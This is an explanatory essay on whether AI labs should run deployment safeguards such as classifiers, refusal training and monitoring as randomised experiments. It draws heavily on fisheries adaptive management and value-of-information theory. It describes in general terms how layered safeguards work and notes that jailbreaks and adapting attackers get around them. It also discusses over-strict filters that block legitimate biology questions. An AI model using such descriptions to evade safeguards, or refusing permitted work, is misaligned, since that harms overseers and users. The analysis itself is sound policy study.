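# Should AI Deployment Safeguards Be Designed as Deliberate Experiments?

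## What does it mean to run a safeguard as an experiment?

In adaptive management, people who run fisheries, forests and wildlife reserves treat their own decisions as a source of evidence. Ecologists developed the approach in the 1970s for systems that they could not model well or study in a laboratory. In its more ambitious form, managers disturb a system on purpose, for example by catching fewer fish than usual or releasing more water, because they can learn something from the response that they would not learn from years of steady management.

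Companies that offer AI models to the public face a similar problem. They use safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm a deployed model can do, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring, account bans, and limits on who gets access. A company decides how strict to make these safeguards based on tests and judgement, and then millions of people start using the model. It is an open question whether the company should deliberately vary its safeguards to learn what they do, as some fishery managers have done with their harvests.

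### One request and the safeguards it meets

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot which component of a snake's venom makes blood pressure fall sharply. Scientists isolated such components to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), about one of the company's Claude models, uses that history to illustrate how hard it is to separate helpful from harmful uses of AI in biology.

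Developers sort users into access tiers, so the student's account determines part of the outcome before any filter checks the question. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also offered the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Mythos 5. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers first access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. The student has no such status and gets the general version.

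An input classifier comes next. This smaller AI system scores how likely a request is to fall in a restricted category, and the system steps in when the score exceeds a threshold set by the developer. Anthropic trains its biology classifier from written rules for what is in and out of scope. Requests it flags go to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous requests, but also more requests from students. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by an association of AI developers, describes a variant called a linear probe, which uses less computation. It reads the model's internal activations instead of the text, and engineers can easily make its threshold stricter or looser.

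If the question gets past the classifier, the model itself may refuse. Developers train the model to refuse by showing it examples and rewarding the answers that human raters, or another AI system, prefer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can apply a more conservative boundary on what it will answer for users flagged as potentially high risk. Adversarial phrasings known as jailbreaks can get around refusals, but if developers patch a model too eagerly, it starts declining ordinary medical questions.

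An output classifier then checks the answer while the model is writing it, and can cut it off midway. Afterwards, staff and automated systems search stored conversations for patterns that don't show in any single message, such as a dangerous task split into harmless-looking steps or spread over several accounts. Human reviewers read some of the flagged cases. When Astra is used with tools, OpenAI also monitors all of that use for signs that the model is misbehaving. As a last resort, the company ends the session, bans the account or, in severe cases, goes to the police.

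These layers overlap, which makes any one of them hard to judge. If the input classifier were removed, refusal training might stop nearly all the same requests or hardly any, and the daily count of blocked messages can't show which. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. It also verified that the new classifier would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use research material. But the announcement describes no comparison between users under the old classifier and users under the new one. The 85% figure measures the change in how often the filter fires, not the effect of either version on actual misuse or on the work of the people it blocked.

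### Three ways of learning from a policy

Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, describe three ways to learn from managing a system. In trial and error, managers start with more or less haphazard choices and later pick from those that gave better results. In passive adaptive management, they build a single best model from the data so far, act as though it were correct, and update it as results come in. In active adaptive management, or probing, they consider several rival models and choose a policy that balances expected short-term performance against the long-term value of knowing which model is right.

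The word "passive" is slightly misleading, because a passive manager may change a great deal. In 1985 the managers of the Florida Everglades adopted the Rainfall Plan, which released water into the national park in a pattern closer to the natural one. Wading birds had declined drastically, and the planners hoped to restore the ecosystem that had supported them. Walters and Holling classed the plan as passive, even though it was a large disturbance, because its justification rested on a single hypothesis, that the animals need the natural pattern. They suggested two other hypotheses. White ibises might have shifted their nesting north to the Carolinas, or the birds might have depended on marshes at the edge of the system, mostly outside the area the plan affected. If either was true, the birds would fail to recover and the monitoring would not show why.

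One of Walters and Holling's two objections to passive management in general was that it is likely to confound the effects of management with those of the environment. Some fisheries have more than fifty years of records, and scientists still argue bitterly over how much of a decline was due to fishing and how much to changing conditions. A lab that tightens a classifier in August and sees fewer abusive requests in September has the same problem. The classifier may have deterred abusers, or they may have moved to a less guarded model that a rival released that same month. The lab can't tell which, because it applied one policy to everybody and has nothing to compare against.

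More data of the same kind will not cure the other objection. A wrong model and the right one can predict identical results for as long as managers behave as if the wrong one were true. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, showed this with the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Records from 1939 to 1973 gave the number of fish that spawned and the number of their offspring that reached the fishery four years later. Over the recent range, more spawners had meant proportionally more offspring. Beyond that range, many curves fitted the records equally well. In an exercise Walters gives equations for two of them, where S is the number of spawners in millions, R the number of offspring in millions and w a random term for good and bad years:

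- a humped curve, R = S · exp(1.96 − 0.44S + w), on which crowding eventually reduces the number of offspring;
- a levelling curve, R = S · exp(w) / (0.1237 + 0.1025S), on which extra spawners always add something, though less and less.

With w set to zero, the equations give these values:

| Spawners (millions) | Offspring, humped curve (millions) | Offspring, levelling curve (millions) |
|---|---|---|
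| 0.5 | 2.85 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 4.57 | 4.42 |
| 2 | 5.89 | 6.08 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 6.96 |
| 4 | 4.89 | 7.49 |

At one million spawners, the curves are about 3% apart. But the random term has a standard deviation of 0.3, so in roughly one year out of three the run is more than 35% above the curve or more than 26% below it. A manager who holds the river near one million spawners could keep careful records for a very long time without learning which curve is right. At four million, the gap is more than 50%, and a few seasons might be enough to tell. Walters wrote that successfully keeping the number of spawners the same every year "absolutely prevents learning" about which number would be best.

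A very strict classifier can put a lab in the same position. One employee believes that nearly everyone it blocks is a student or a nurse, and that a looser setting would do no harm. A colleague believes that it is stopping a few capable attackers. Both expect no disasters under the strict setting, so the fact that none have occurred doesn't show which of them is right.

### Where the idea came from

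The obvious test for the salmon was to let more fish spawn and see what happened. Walters and a colleague, Ray Hilborn, had proposed it ten years before the book, in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems* (1975), a report that became a journal article in 1976. They observed that fishery scientists usually estimated a model, computed the best harvest from it and recommended that harvest. A fishery run this way could settle into a suboptimal equilibrium that produced none of the data needed to find the best one. Their remedy was "dual" control, a method from control engineering that chooses each action both to steer a system and to learn how it responds. They calculated that an experimental increase in spawners on the Fraser was worthwhile.

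Some biologists strongly opposed it. They said that fishermen would lose catch in the short run, along with any confidence they had in the managers, and that more basic research could settle the matter without upsetting the existing balance. Walters took the first objection seriously but dismissed the second, because small studies in limited areas could not show how disease would spread through a crowded river or whether a larger run would colonise new spawning grounds.

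Holling (1978), in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, extended the adaptive approach well beyond fish harvests. In a series of workshops, scientists, managers and policymakers built a computer model together, tested options on it, and kept monitoring after they had chosen one. *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a digest of the book from IIASA, the Austrian research institute that hosted much of the work, counted some 30 applications since 1974, including a ski village in the Alps and insecticide spraying in Canadian forests. This work stressed that programmes will go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and that managers should build in the means to notice and adjust. Walters's 1986 book went further, arguing that managers should actively seek informative responses, with "probing, deliberately experimental policies" as a basic part of the job. Holling agreed, writing in the foreword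 to Walters's summary of the book that "we do not learn from a system that is constant."

Rist, Campbell and Frost complain that people increasingly simplify or misrepresent adaptive management. In *Passive and active adaptive management*, Williams (2011) calls the line between the two forms key but somewhat ambiguous. The 1990 definition still gives a usable test. Management is active if the managers chose the policy partly for what it would reveal. By that test, a lab that adjusts a threshold, watches the complaints and adjusts it again is practicing passive adaptive management.

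### Varying one classifier

Suppose a lab uses a classifier to score biology requests from 0 to 100 and blocks every request that scores above 50. The threshold of 50 is the baseline, the policy that would be in force without the experiment.

In the simplest design, the lab randomly assigns accounts to two groups, called arms. One arm keeps the threshold at 50 and the other moves to 60, which lets more requests through. If the arms are large, random assignment will give them much the same mix of students, nurses and people with bad intentions, and both will be exposed to the same news and model updates. If blocked requests, complaints or later account bans then differ by more than chance would explain, the threshold is the likely cause. This design deals with the confounding, but it deals with the salmon problem only if the two thresholds are far enough apart for the rival beliefs to predict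 different results. It is also better to randomise accounts than single requests, because a student who sends a blocked question again might otherwise get the other threshold.

A holdout suits a new safeguard. The lab adds, say, a second classifier for nearly everyone but leaves a small random group without it to see what happens in its absence. A lab could also do the reverse, keeping the baseline safeguards for all users and giving one random group an extra layer, such as human review of borderline answers. Nobody then has less protection than before, although some people in that group will wait longer or be refused answers they should have had.

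In a staggered rollout, every group gets the measure eventually, at different times and in an order that allows comparison. Walters and Holling called their version a "staircase" design. Their reason for wanting it was Canada's Salmonid Enhancement Program, a $300 million effort that began in 1974 and put most of its early money into large hatcheries. The hatcheries did well at first, but then the survival of their fish at sea collapsed. The programme's biologists blamed warm water in the North Pacific. When critics replied that wild salmon in the same ocean showed no consistent drop, defenders answered that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warmth. The only way to rule out that explanation was to start more hatcheries later and see whether they went through the same rise and fall.

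A new classifier could easily follow the same pattern, working well in its first month and badly by its fourth. If the lab turned it on for everyone on the same day, the lab can't tell whether attackers have learned to get around it or the mix of requests has changed. If the lab instead starts different groups at different times, a decline about three months after each group's start suggests that the cause is related to how long the classifier has been in use, while a decline in the same calendar month across all groups suggests an outside cause. This inference is weaker than it would be for hatcheries, because attackers in different groups can share methods.

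Developers already deploy models in stages, which resembles an experiment, but they learn less from it. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a developer releases a powerful model first to verified commercial customers, then to credentialed researchers and academics, and then to the public. Each stage provides data for the next. But the most trusted users get access first, so a difference between stages may simply reflect who was in them.

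Red-teaming, in which a developer asks skilled people to attack its safeguards, tests whether a determined expert can get through. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find, and tests of a classifier on prepared examples before release provide similar evidence. OpenAI bases its statement that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company. Because such evidence doesn't come from ordinary use, it cannot show how many students give up after a block, or whether a would-be attacker who meets one rephrases the request or moves to another company's model. Monitoring after release does cover ordinary use, but only under the single policy in force at the time.

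A live experiment could fill that gap, and the argument over whether to run one resembles the argument over the Fraser. Supporters can point out that a lab doesn't remove its uncertainty by keeping the current setting. A strict setting also hurts the people whose questions it blocks, and that harm leaves little trace. Opponents can answer that a fishery manager who guesses wrong usually loses some years of catch, whereas Anthropic said it blocked so much biology at launch because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". A looser threshold might also hurt people who don't use the model and so are in neither arm of the experiment. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how often a weaker setting would lead to harm and whether an experiment of tolerable size could detect it. They also disagree about how much risk a company may accept on other people's behalf to get information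 it might use later.

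## How can probing repay what it costs?

Fishermen on the Fraser could easily see what they would lose in an experiment, because every extra salmon left to spawn was one they could not catch. The benefit was harder to see because it would come years later, and only if the river could support a larger run, which nobody knew. Walters and Holling cited analyses in which a move to larger spawning stocks was worth as much as half a billion dollars to the fishing industry. Other scientists defended the existing level. Walters and Holling wrote that the existing policy tends to win the usual "battle of the models" because it has worked so far and requires nobody to accept a loss. They preferred that the two camps write down what each policy would be worth if one camp was right, and what it would be worth if the other was.

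### One stock

The simplest table of this kind has two policies and two hypotheses:

| Policy | Value if the current stock is the best size | Value if a larger stock would be better |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the status quo | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Experimentally increase the stock | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Each number is the expected long-term value of a policy, relative to 1.0 for the status quo. The status quo has the same value in both columns because a manager who never lets the stock grow never benefits from a larger one. The figures for the experiment also include what happens after it ends. To estimate them, analysts simulate years of noisy data, the manager's changing beliefs, and the eventual move to whichever policy looks better. A value of 2.0 therefore means that some years of low returns are followed by much higher ones, while 0.5 means that the low returns bring no later gain.

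If p is the probability that the current stock is already the best size, the experiment is worth 0.5p + 2.0(1 − p) on average, or 2.0 − 1.5p. This is more than 1.0 whenever p is below 2/3. So a manager who is 60% sure that the status quo is optimal should still experiment, for an expected value of 1.1. More generally, if an experiment gains G when the hopeful hypothesis is true and loses C when it is false, the break-even value of p is G / (G + C). Here G is 1.0 and C is 0.5.

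Some managers would ignore the average and look only at the 0.5. Walters and Holling thought many decision makers might personally prefer to avoid the worst case, but that this preference was hard to justify in someone who must represent the public's varied interests. They also admitted that decision theorists had no generally accepted way to choose the best public policy from such a table. Averaging is easiest to defend when a failed experiment loses some years of catch but does no permanent damage.

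Walters and Holling also hoped the table would frustrate people. A manager who dislikes both rows has a reason to look for a third, such as an experiment that puts less at risk.

### Ten stocks

One such option is to experiment on only part of the resource. Suppose an agency manages ten similar lakes under the same baseline policy, and someone proposes a new policy whose effects in any lake are unlikely to last more than a year. For a hypothetical case like this one, Walters and Holling used the following values per lake per year:

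| Policy | Conservative hypothesis | Optimistic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Experimental | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Under the conservative hypothesis, the baseline is already the best policy, so p is now the probability that the new policy will fail. If the agency must treat all ten lakes alike and will learn nothing from the result, the break-even rule from the single stock applies. The new policy could gain 0.2 or lose 0.5, so the agency should adopt it only if p is below 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

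Suppose the agency thinks success and failure are equally likely, and it can try the new policy in one lake for one year. That lake will produce 0.85 on average, which is 0.15 less than the baseline. Suppose also that one year is enough to show whether the policy works. If it does, the agency moves all ten lakes to it and gains 2.0 a year. If it doesn't, the agency returns the one lake to the baseline and loses nothing more. The expected gain is therefore 1.0 in each later year, more than six times the expected loss from the trial.

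The trial's expected gain is so much larger than its expected loss because the loss falls on one lake for one year, while the gain applies to ten lakes for as long as the agency manages them. Walters and Holling observed that the balance of learning and risk often does not favour experiments on a unique system, but that the balance changes drastically when there are many similar systems. Even an agency that puts the chance of failure at 90% could accept a one-lake trial, because it expects to lose 0.43 in the trial year and gain 0.2 in each later year, which makes up the loss during the third later year. At 99%, it would need about 25 years.

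### What one noisy year can teach

One year's result from a real lake can't settle whether the new policy works there. In the example, Walters and Holling assumed that each lake's yearly result varies around its true average with a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5. A lake where the policy works, averaging 1.2, will still produce less than 0.7 in about one year out of six, and a lake where it fails, averaging 0.5, will produce more than 1.0 just as often.

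The agency can still adjust its beliefs by the right amount, using Bayes' theorem:

p(next year) = L · p / [L · p + L′ · (1 − p)]

L is the likelihood of the year's result if the conservative hypothesis is true, and L′ is its likelihood if the optimistic one is. Suppose the agency starts at even odds and the trial lake produces 1.2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this result is about 2.7 times as likely under the optimistic hypothesis as under the conservative one, so the probability of failure drops from 50% to 27%. A result of 0.5 would raise it to 73%. A result of 0.85 would leave it at 50%, because that result is equally likely under both hypotheses.

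At 27%, the agency is just below the 2/7 threshold, so it should move all ten lakes to the new policy. But if the new policy is better, a trial in a single lake will justify the move only about half the time. If it is worse, the agency will still adopt it about 9% of the time. These errors reduce the expected gain in each later year from 1.0 to 0.30. The agency can make fewer errors by trying the policy in more lakes at once, but it then loses more if the policy fails.

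The following figures show the trade-off for an agency that starts at even odds, runs one year-long trial, and then chooses a permanent policy. They are based on the assumption that good and bad years occur independently in each lake.

| Lakes in the trial | Expected cost in the trial year | Expected gain in each later year | Net gain after 1 later year | Net gain after 2 | Net gain after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
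| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.96 | −0.54 | 0.42 | 8.1 |

Of these three sizes, the one-lake trial is best if an agency cares about only one later year, and the ten-lake trial is best if it cares about ten.

In practice an agency can decide again every year, which makes the problem harder. Walters and Holling solved it with stochastic dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the planning period and works backwards. At each step, for every possible value of p, the computer finds how many lakes to put under the new policy to maximize this year's return plus the value of what the agency will know next year. They found that the agency should use the new policy in all ten lakes if the chance of failure is below about 45%, and in progressively fewer as the chance rises above that.

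The cutoff without learning was 29%, so between 29% and 45% the agency should put every lake under a policy that it expects to do worse this year than the baseline. At 45%, the expected loss is 1.15 of the 10 that the lakes would otherwise produce. A scientist designing the same study would use the new policy in five lakes every year, because an even split gives the most precise comparison. Walters and Holling saw nothing in their results that corresponded to the usual standards of statistical significance. They suspected that most agencies would do better with large experiments and crude monitoring than with the small, precise studies that ecologists favour.

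### When the lakes share their weather

Walters and Holling found that if a warm summer or a dry winter affects all the lakes together, the agency should try the new policy in fewer lakes, and a lower probability of failure is enough reason not to experiment at all.

When lakes share the same weather, each extra lake under the new policy costs as much as before but adds less evidence. If shared weather accounts for half the variance in each lake's results, the average of ten lakes under the new policy is only about as precise as the average of two independent ones. Lakes left under the baseline become more useful, because their results show whether the year was good or bad. If the lakes varied independently, the agency would learn nothing from them, since both hypotheses predict 1.0 for lakes under the baseline.

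Walters considered salmon stocks that spawn in the same watershed, and so experience the same river flows and much the same ocean. If managers have always treated such stocks alike, no analysis can separate the effects of the policy from those of the environment. Pooling the data does not automatically help, because the analyst must also estimate the common effects, and may get worse estimates than from studying each stock alone. Walters suggested that managers consider deliberately treating the stocks differently.

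Animals can also move between experimental areas. Pink salmon recolonised the upper Fraser more than 30 years after a disaster had virtually destroyed the stocks there. Fish that swim from untreated areas into a small treated area can hide the effect of the treatment. Larger areas reduce this problem, but they are fewer and harder to sample well. Walters advised monitoring small areas and applying policy changes to larger groups of them.

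When the agency adds up the results from ten lakes, it also assumes that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Walters thought this reasonable for small trout lakes in California's Sierra Nevada, where anglers have hundreds of others to choose from. It is much less reasonable when a lake supports a community of fishermen and resort owners who cannot easily go elsewhere. The agency may then have to treat every local failure as a failure of the whole programme, which leaves little room for experiments.

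### Why small changes teach so little

Small experimental changes to the policy, which a cautious manager might try as a compromise, do poorly in these calculations because they lower average returns without speeding up learning much.

The humped and levelling curves for the Fraser sockeye cross between one and two million spawners. Their predictions therefore differ by only about 3% at two million, double the usual number, and a season at that level reveals almost nothing about which curve is right. At four million they differ by more than 50%. The manager gives up a million fish that season in the smaller experiment and three million in the larger one. But the information from a season grows with the square of the gap between the predictions, measured here on a logarithmic scale, so one season at four million provides about as much information as 170 seasons at two million.

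Walters and Donald Ludwig found the same pattern when they calculated the best policy for a salmon stock when the only unknown was how strongly crowding reduces the number of offspring. The manager should ignore the uncertainty if it was small, but let about twice the usual number of fish spawn if it was large. It never seemed worthwhile to "dither" in between. *Adaptive Probing Strategies for Age-Structured Fish Stocks* makes a related case for strong contrast in catch and fishing effort, which let managers easily find a nearly optimal stock size even with very simple models. Without that contrast, they could not recognise that they were overfishing, even after the researchers had corrected for some of the errors in the data.

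In another of Walters's examples, the best action is one that would not be best if either hypothesis were known to be true. He divided the possible size of a fish stock into ten levels and let the manager choose each year how many levels to leave unfished, up to five. The two hypotheses agreed about what would happen after heavy fishing but disagreed about light fishing. If the manager knew which was true, leaving five levels would never be best. But when the stock stood at level five and each hypothesis had at least a one-in-four chance of being true, the best choice was to leave all five levels, which meant catching nothing that year, because the manager could probably tell from the next year's stock which hypothesis was right.

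This argument supports large changes only up to a point. In the summary of his book, Walters drew the possible changes in policy as a doughnut. In the hole, the changes are so small that uncertainty grows, because the system is slowly changing while the manager learns nothing. Outside the doughnut, the risks are indefensible. The doughnut is the range where a manager can learn at a tolerable risk. He called finding that range a major challenge, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it exists for every system. Every change large enough to be informative may also be too dangerous. Better monitoring helps because it makes the effects of smaller changes detectable.

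### What perfect knowledge would be worth

Before designing an experiment, a manager can ask how much knowing the answer would be worth. Williams and Johnson (2015), in *Value of information in natural resource management*, describe the expected value of perfect information as the average of the maxima minus the maximum of the average. The average of the maxima is the value of the best action under each hypothesis, averaged across hypotheses according to their probabilities. The maximum of the average is the highest average value the manager can get from a single action chosen without knowing which hypothesis is true.

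For the ten lakes at even odds, an agency that knew the truth would get 1.0 per lake half the time and 1.2 the other half, or 1.1 on average. Without that knowledge, it can do no better than the baseline's 1.0. The difference, the expected value of perfect information, is 0.1 per lake, or 1.0 a year for all ten, which equals the gain from the conclusive trial. The 0.30 from a single noisy lake is the expected value of sample information, which measures the gain from imperfect evidence. It can never exceed the value of perfect information, so a manager who finds that perfect knowledge would be worth very little can drop the experiment at once.

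Information is most valuable when the choice between policies is closest. In the example, the value of perfect information peaks at about 1.43 a year when the chance of failure is 2/7, where the agency would be indifferent between the two policies. It falls to zero as the agency becomes certain either way. It can also be zero when scientists disagree strongly, because the same action may be best under all their models. In that case managers need no further analysis, as Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014) point out in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, a paper on controlling epidemics.

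In real cases, the gain from learning can be small. Williams and Johnson discuss the pink-footed geese that breed on Svalbard, which European countries wanted to hunt sustainably while keeping the population near 60,000. Scientists had nine competing models of the population. Finding out which was right would have raised the value of management by only 3.0%. Learning only how the geese survive would have raised it by 2.2%, and learning only how they reproduce would have raised it by 0.1%.

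Results like the one for the geese are common. In *On valuing information in adaptive-management models* (2010), Moore and McCarthy observed that the best active policy was very similar to the best passive one in many of the problems researchers had studied. They called this seemingly paradoxical, since it implies that managers who don't know what to do should make very little effort to find out. Walters had similarly found, in *Optimum Escapements in the Face of Alternative Recruitment Hypotheses* (1981), that a simpler policy that ignores the value of information usually comes close to the best one, but he still concluded that every fishery plan should include regular probing.

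In his 1986 book, Walters gave a more careful answer, arguing that a deliberate experiment is worthwhile only under two conditions. The policy that looks best when the value of learning is ignored must keep the system within the range of recent experience, and at least one plausible model must predict something better outside that range. If the policy that looks best already departs greatly from past practice, the manager will learn from it anyway. Walters added that long periods of steady management tend to create both conditions, since some plausible model will always predict better results outside the range already tried. He is right, but such a model may still be improbable, and if the chance of failure is 99%, the benefits of even the one-lake trial take 25 years to outweigh its losses.

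All these calculations also assume that one of the candidate models is right, or nearly right. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, simulated a fishery in which this assumption was false and learning made things much worse. The manager had two models. The first predicted the fish population badly but was right about the stock size at which the population grows fastest, which is all a manager needs to know to set the best quota. The second predicted the population very well but put that size too low, so its quotas led to overfishing. The manager began 99% confident in the first model but was nearly certain of the second after a single update, and both the stock and the catch fell. The decline didn't count against the second model, which had predicted it. Adding dozens of alternative models helped only slightly.

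In that simulation, the value of information was negative. The result counts against passive learning at least as much as against probing. Boettiger notes that the manager could have discovered the error by cutting the quota as an experiment, which would have let the stock grow into a range where the favoured model forecast badly, but warns that such exploration is not always a good idea.

### How far ahead the manager looks

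An experiment requires sacrifices now and brings benefits later, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much weight the manager gives to later years. The 2.0 in the first decision table consists mostly of future harvests. Walters and Holling pointed out that discounting those harvests heavily shrinks the figure and weakens the case for the experiment.

Discounting weakens the case for probing most when learning is slow. The one-lake trial at even odds makes up its losses in the first year afterwards, so it would be worthwhile at almost any discount rate. Sockeye on the Fraser take four years to produce each new data point, so if the manager needed ten generations to reach a conclusion, the benefits would begin after forty years. At a discount rate of 5%, a fish caught then counts for about a seventh of a fish caught today. *How we value the future affects our desire to learn* (Moore,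 Hauser and McCarthy, 2008) examined a theoretical population that could fall too low to harvest and would then recover at an unknown rate. With a discount rate of 5% a year, there was little benefit in managing that population so as to learn.

A manager who cares more about the future should not necessarily experiment more. When they tested other forms of discounting, which give distant years more weight, the best policies became more conservative about harvesting but did not necessarily involve more active learning. Someone who values future catches has a stronger reason to learn how to increase them, but also a stronger reason not to endanger the stock that will produce them.

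Whether an experiment is worthwhile also depends on the length of the planning period. Most earlier studies used very long or even infinite horizons, which leave plenty of time for the benefits of learning to outweigh the losses from experimenting. Hauser and Possingham (2008), in *Experimental or precautionary?*, compared policies for a hypothetical population over a range of shorter horizons. Over short to medium horizons, the best active policy could be precautionary, favouring an action with known, moderate benefits over one with uncertain benefits that were slightly higher on average. So a manager who takes full account of learning may sometimes be more cautious than one who ignores it, contrary to what the adaptive management literature widely assumed.

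Time and replication also interact. *Active adaptive conservation of threatened species in the face of uncertainty* (McDonald-Madden et al., 2010) examines how to protect Tasmanian devils from a contagious facial cancer when nobody knew how long the disease stays hidden or which of three measures worked best. The best combination of measures depended on both the number of sites the managers had and the number of years remaining.

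### When to spend nothing on learning

Monitoring costs money that a manager could spend on the resource itself. Moore, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Two-step adaptive management for choosing between two management actions*, considered a manager with a fixed budget who can test two actions, and then spends whatever is left on the one that looks better. A test is worthwhile if

value of the information + benefits produced during the test > share of the budget spent on the test × expected benefit of the whole budget once the manager has the information.

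The right-hand side is what the manager gives up by having less to spend later. As testing becomes less useful, the best amount of it often drops abruptly from a substantial amount to zero rather than shrinking gradually. In one example, the budget is 500, each application of an action costs 5, and monitoring it costs another 3. When results vary between applications with a standard deviation of 20, the manager should spend about 50 on testing. With somewhat noisier results, the manager should spend more, because a reliable answer takes more trials. By the time the standard deviation reaches 37, no test is worth its cost, and the manager should choose the action that looks better.

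Similar cutoffs appear when the budget is too small, when monitoring is too expensive, or when one action already looks far better than the other. Within these cutoffs, the best share of the budget to spend on testing was usually under 20%, and it never exceeded a third in several special cases that the researchers could solve exactly. Small projects should spend a larger share of their budget on testing than big ones, although big projects gain more from what they learn. The researchers applied the method to the hihi, an endangered New Zealand bird, whose managers had to choose between feeding it sugar water and a more complete food supplement. As the budget grew, the best number of trials rose, but their share of the budget fell.

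A manager rarely knows the noise or the prior odds well enough to locate a cutoff exactly. According to Moore, Walker and colleagues, this matters less than it seems, because close to a cutoff a large test and no test have almost the same expected benefit. But a manager who runs a large test and gets a bad result can still end up much worse off than one who ran none.

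## When is caution the better choice?

In the ten-lake example, a failed trial halved one lake's output for a year, and the lake recovered after the agency returned to the old policy. The trial was well worth the loss because the lake recovered, the damage stayed in that lake, the agency had nine others, and the trial produced a usable answer within a year. People who oppose an experiment usually doubt that all four conditions hold.

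### Damage that lasts and spreads

Suppose the new policy is to stock the lakes with a foreign species of trout, and streams connect the lakes. As before, the agency thinks success and failure are equally likely, and it tries the trout in one lake. If they do well, it stocks all ten lakes and gains 2.0 a year. If they do badly, there is a chance q that they have brought in a disease that spreads through the streams and permanently halves the value of every lake. In that case the agency loses 5.0 a year, even though it stocked only one lake.

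Leaving aside the small cost of the trial year, the expected gain is 0.5 × 2.0, or 1.0 a year, and the expected loss is 0.5 × q × 5.0, or 2.5q a year. So the trial is worthwhile only if q is below 40%. If the disease would destroy the lakes' entire value of 10 a year, q must be below 20%. More generally, if p is the probability that the new policy fails, G the yearly gain if it succeeds and L the permanent yearly loss from the disease, the agency should go ahead only if

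q < (1 − p) · G / (p · L)

The disease could also escape into waters that the agency doesn't manage, so L can be much larger than 10. With G at 2.0, the limits are:

| Permanent loss per year | Limit on q if failure is 50% likely | Limit on q if failure is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.022% |

The agency may be unable to tell whether q is below such small limits. If a hundred similar failures elsewhere had caused no epidemic, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3%. That is low enough for the first two rows at even odds, but not for the third. The fourth would require a record of about 1,500 failures without an epidemic.

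Even these limits are too high if the agency would eventually have learned the answer without a trial, for example from a neighbouring agency's lakes. If it would have learned the answer safely in ten years, the trial brings only ten extra years of gains, while the disease lasts forever. At a discount rate of 5%, the 40% limit then drops to about 15%.

A small trial area offers little protection against harm that spreads. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, gives forest fires, leaf-eating insects and exotic species as examples of local events that reinforce themselves and spread unpredictably. Scientists may be able to predict that such an event will spread, but they seldom have good enough data to predict where. Beneficial changes can spread in the same way. The pink salmon that recolonised the upper Fraser grew from a few thousand spawners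 in one tributary to several million fish in under forty years. Walters used them to argue that small pilot studies miss important effects, but the same reasoning implies that such studies can also miss harm that spreads.

What should count as irreversible is less clear. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A fisherman never gets back a lost season. The calculation above depends on whether the loss continues every year and whether anybody can stop it. Some cases fall in between. Parma, Amarasekare and colleagues note in *What Can Adaptive Management Do for Our Fish, Forests, Food, and Biodiversity?* that people could in theory tear down a large dam or close a hatchery, but that economic and political interests usually keep them in place.

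Stopping a treatment also may not reverse its effects. The agency can stop stocking trout at any time, but the disease remains. An AI lab can restore a strict classifier threshold within minutes, but it can't take back an answer that a user has already copied.

Walters considers irreversible treatments the hardest case for experimental management, harder than having only one system. He advises looking for a reversible treatment that resembles the irreversible one. For example, nuclear power plants on the Hudson River draw in fish larvae with their cooling water, and environmental groups wanted the operator to build cooling towers, which could cost as much as $1 billion. The plants could instead all shut down for refuelling in the same year, every second year, so that scientists could compare years when the plants took in many larvae with years when they took in few. This would cost several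 million dollars a year. But the comparison can't show effects that take longer than a year or two to appear, and such effects may be part of the reason for building the towers.

### What waiting is worth

Postponing an irreversible action preserves a choice that acting would remove. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping that choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry did so in the same year. Economists call it option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older use of the term.

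The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Nobody yet knows whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Preserving it permanently is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. A government that had to decide once and for all would clear it, because 200 is more than 190, the average of 320 and 60.

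But if the government can wait and find out, it will keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. Waiting is worth the average of 320 and 140, or 230, which is better than clearing the forest now. The option value is 30. If the government would know no more later than it does today, it would gain nothing by waiting and should clear the forest at once.

Option value can change a decision even when development looks far more valuable than preservation. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) considered a tract of Mexican mountain land where a wild relative of corn grows. In their partly hypothetical example, the expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it to breed a perennial corn. Preserved land could still be developed later, and they calculated the value of that option at $328 million. Immediate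 development therefore made sense only if its benefits in the current period exceeded those of preservation by more than $328 million.

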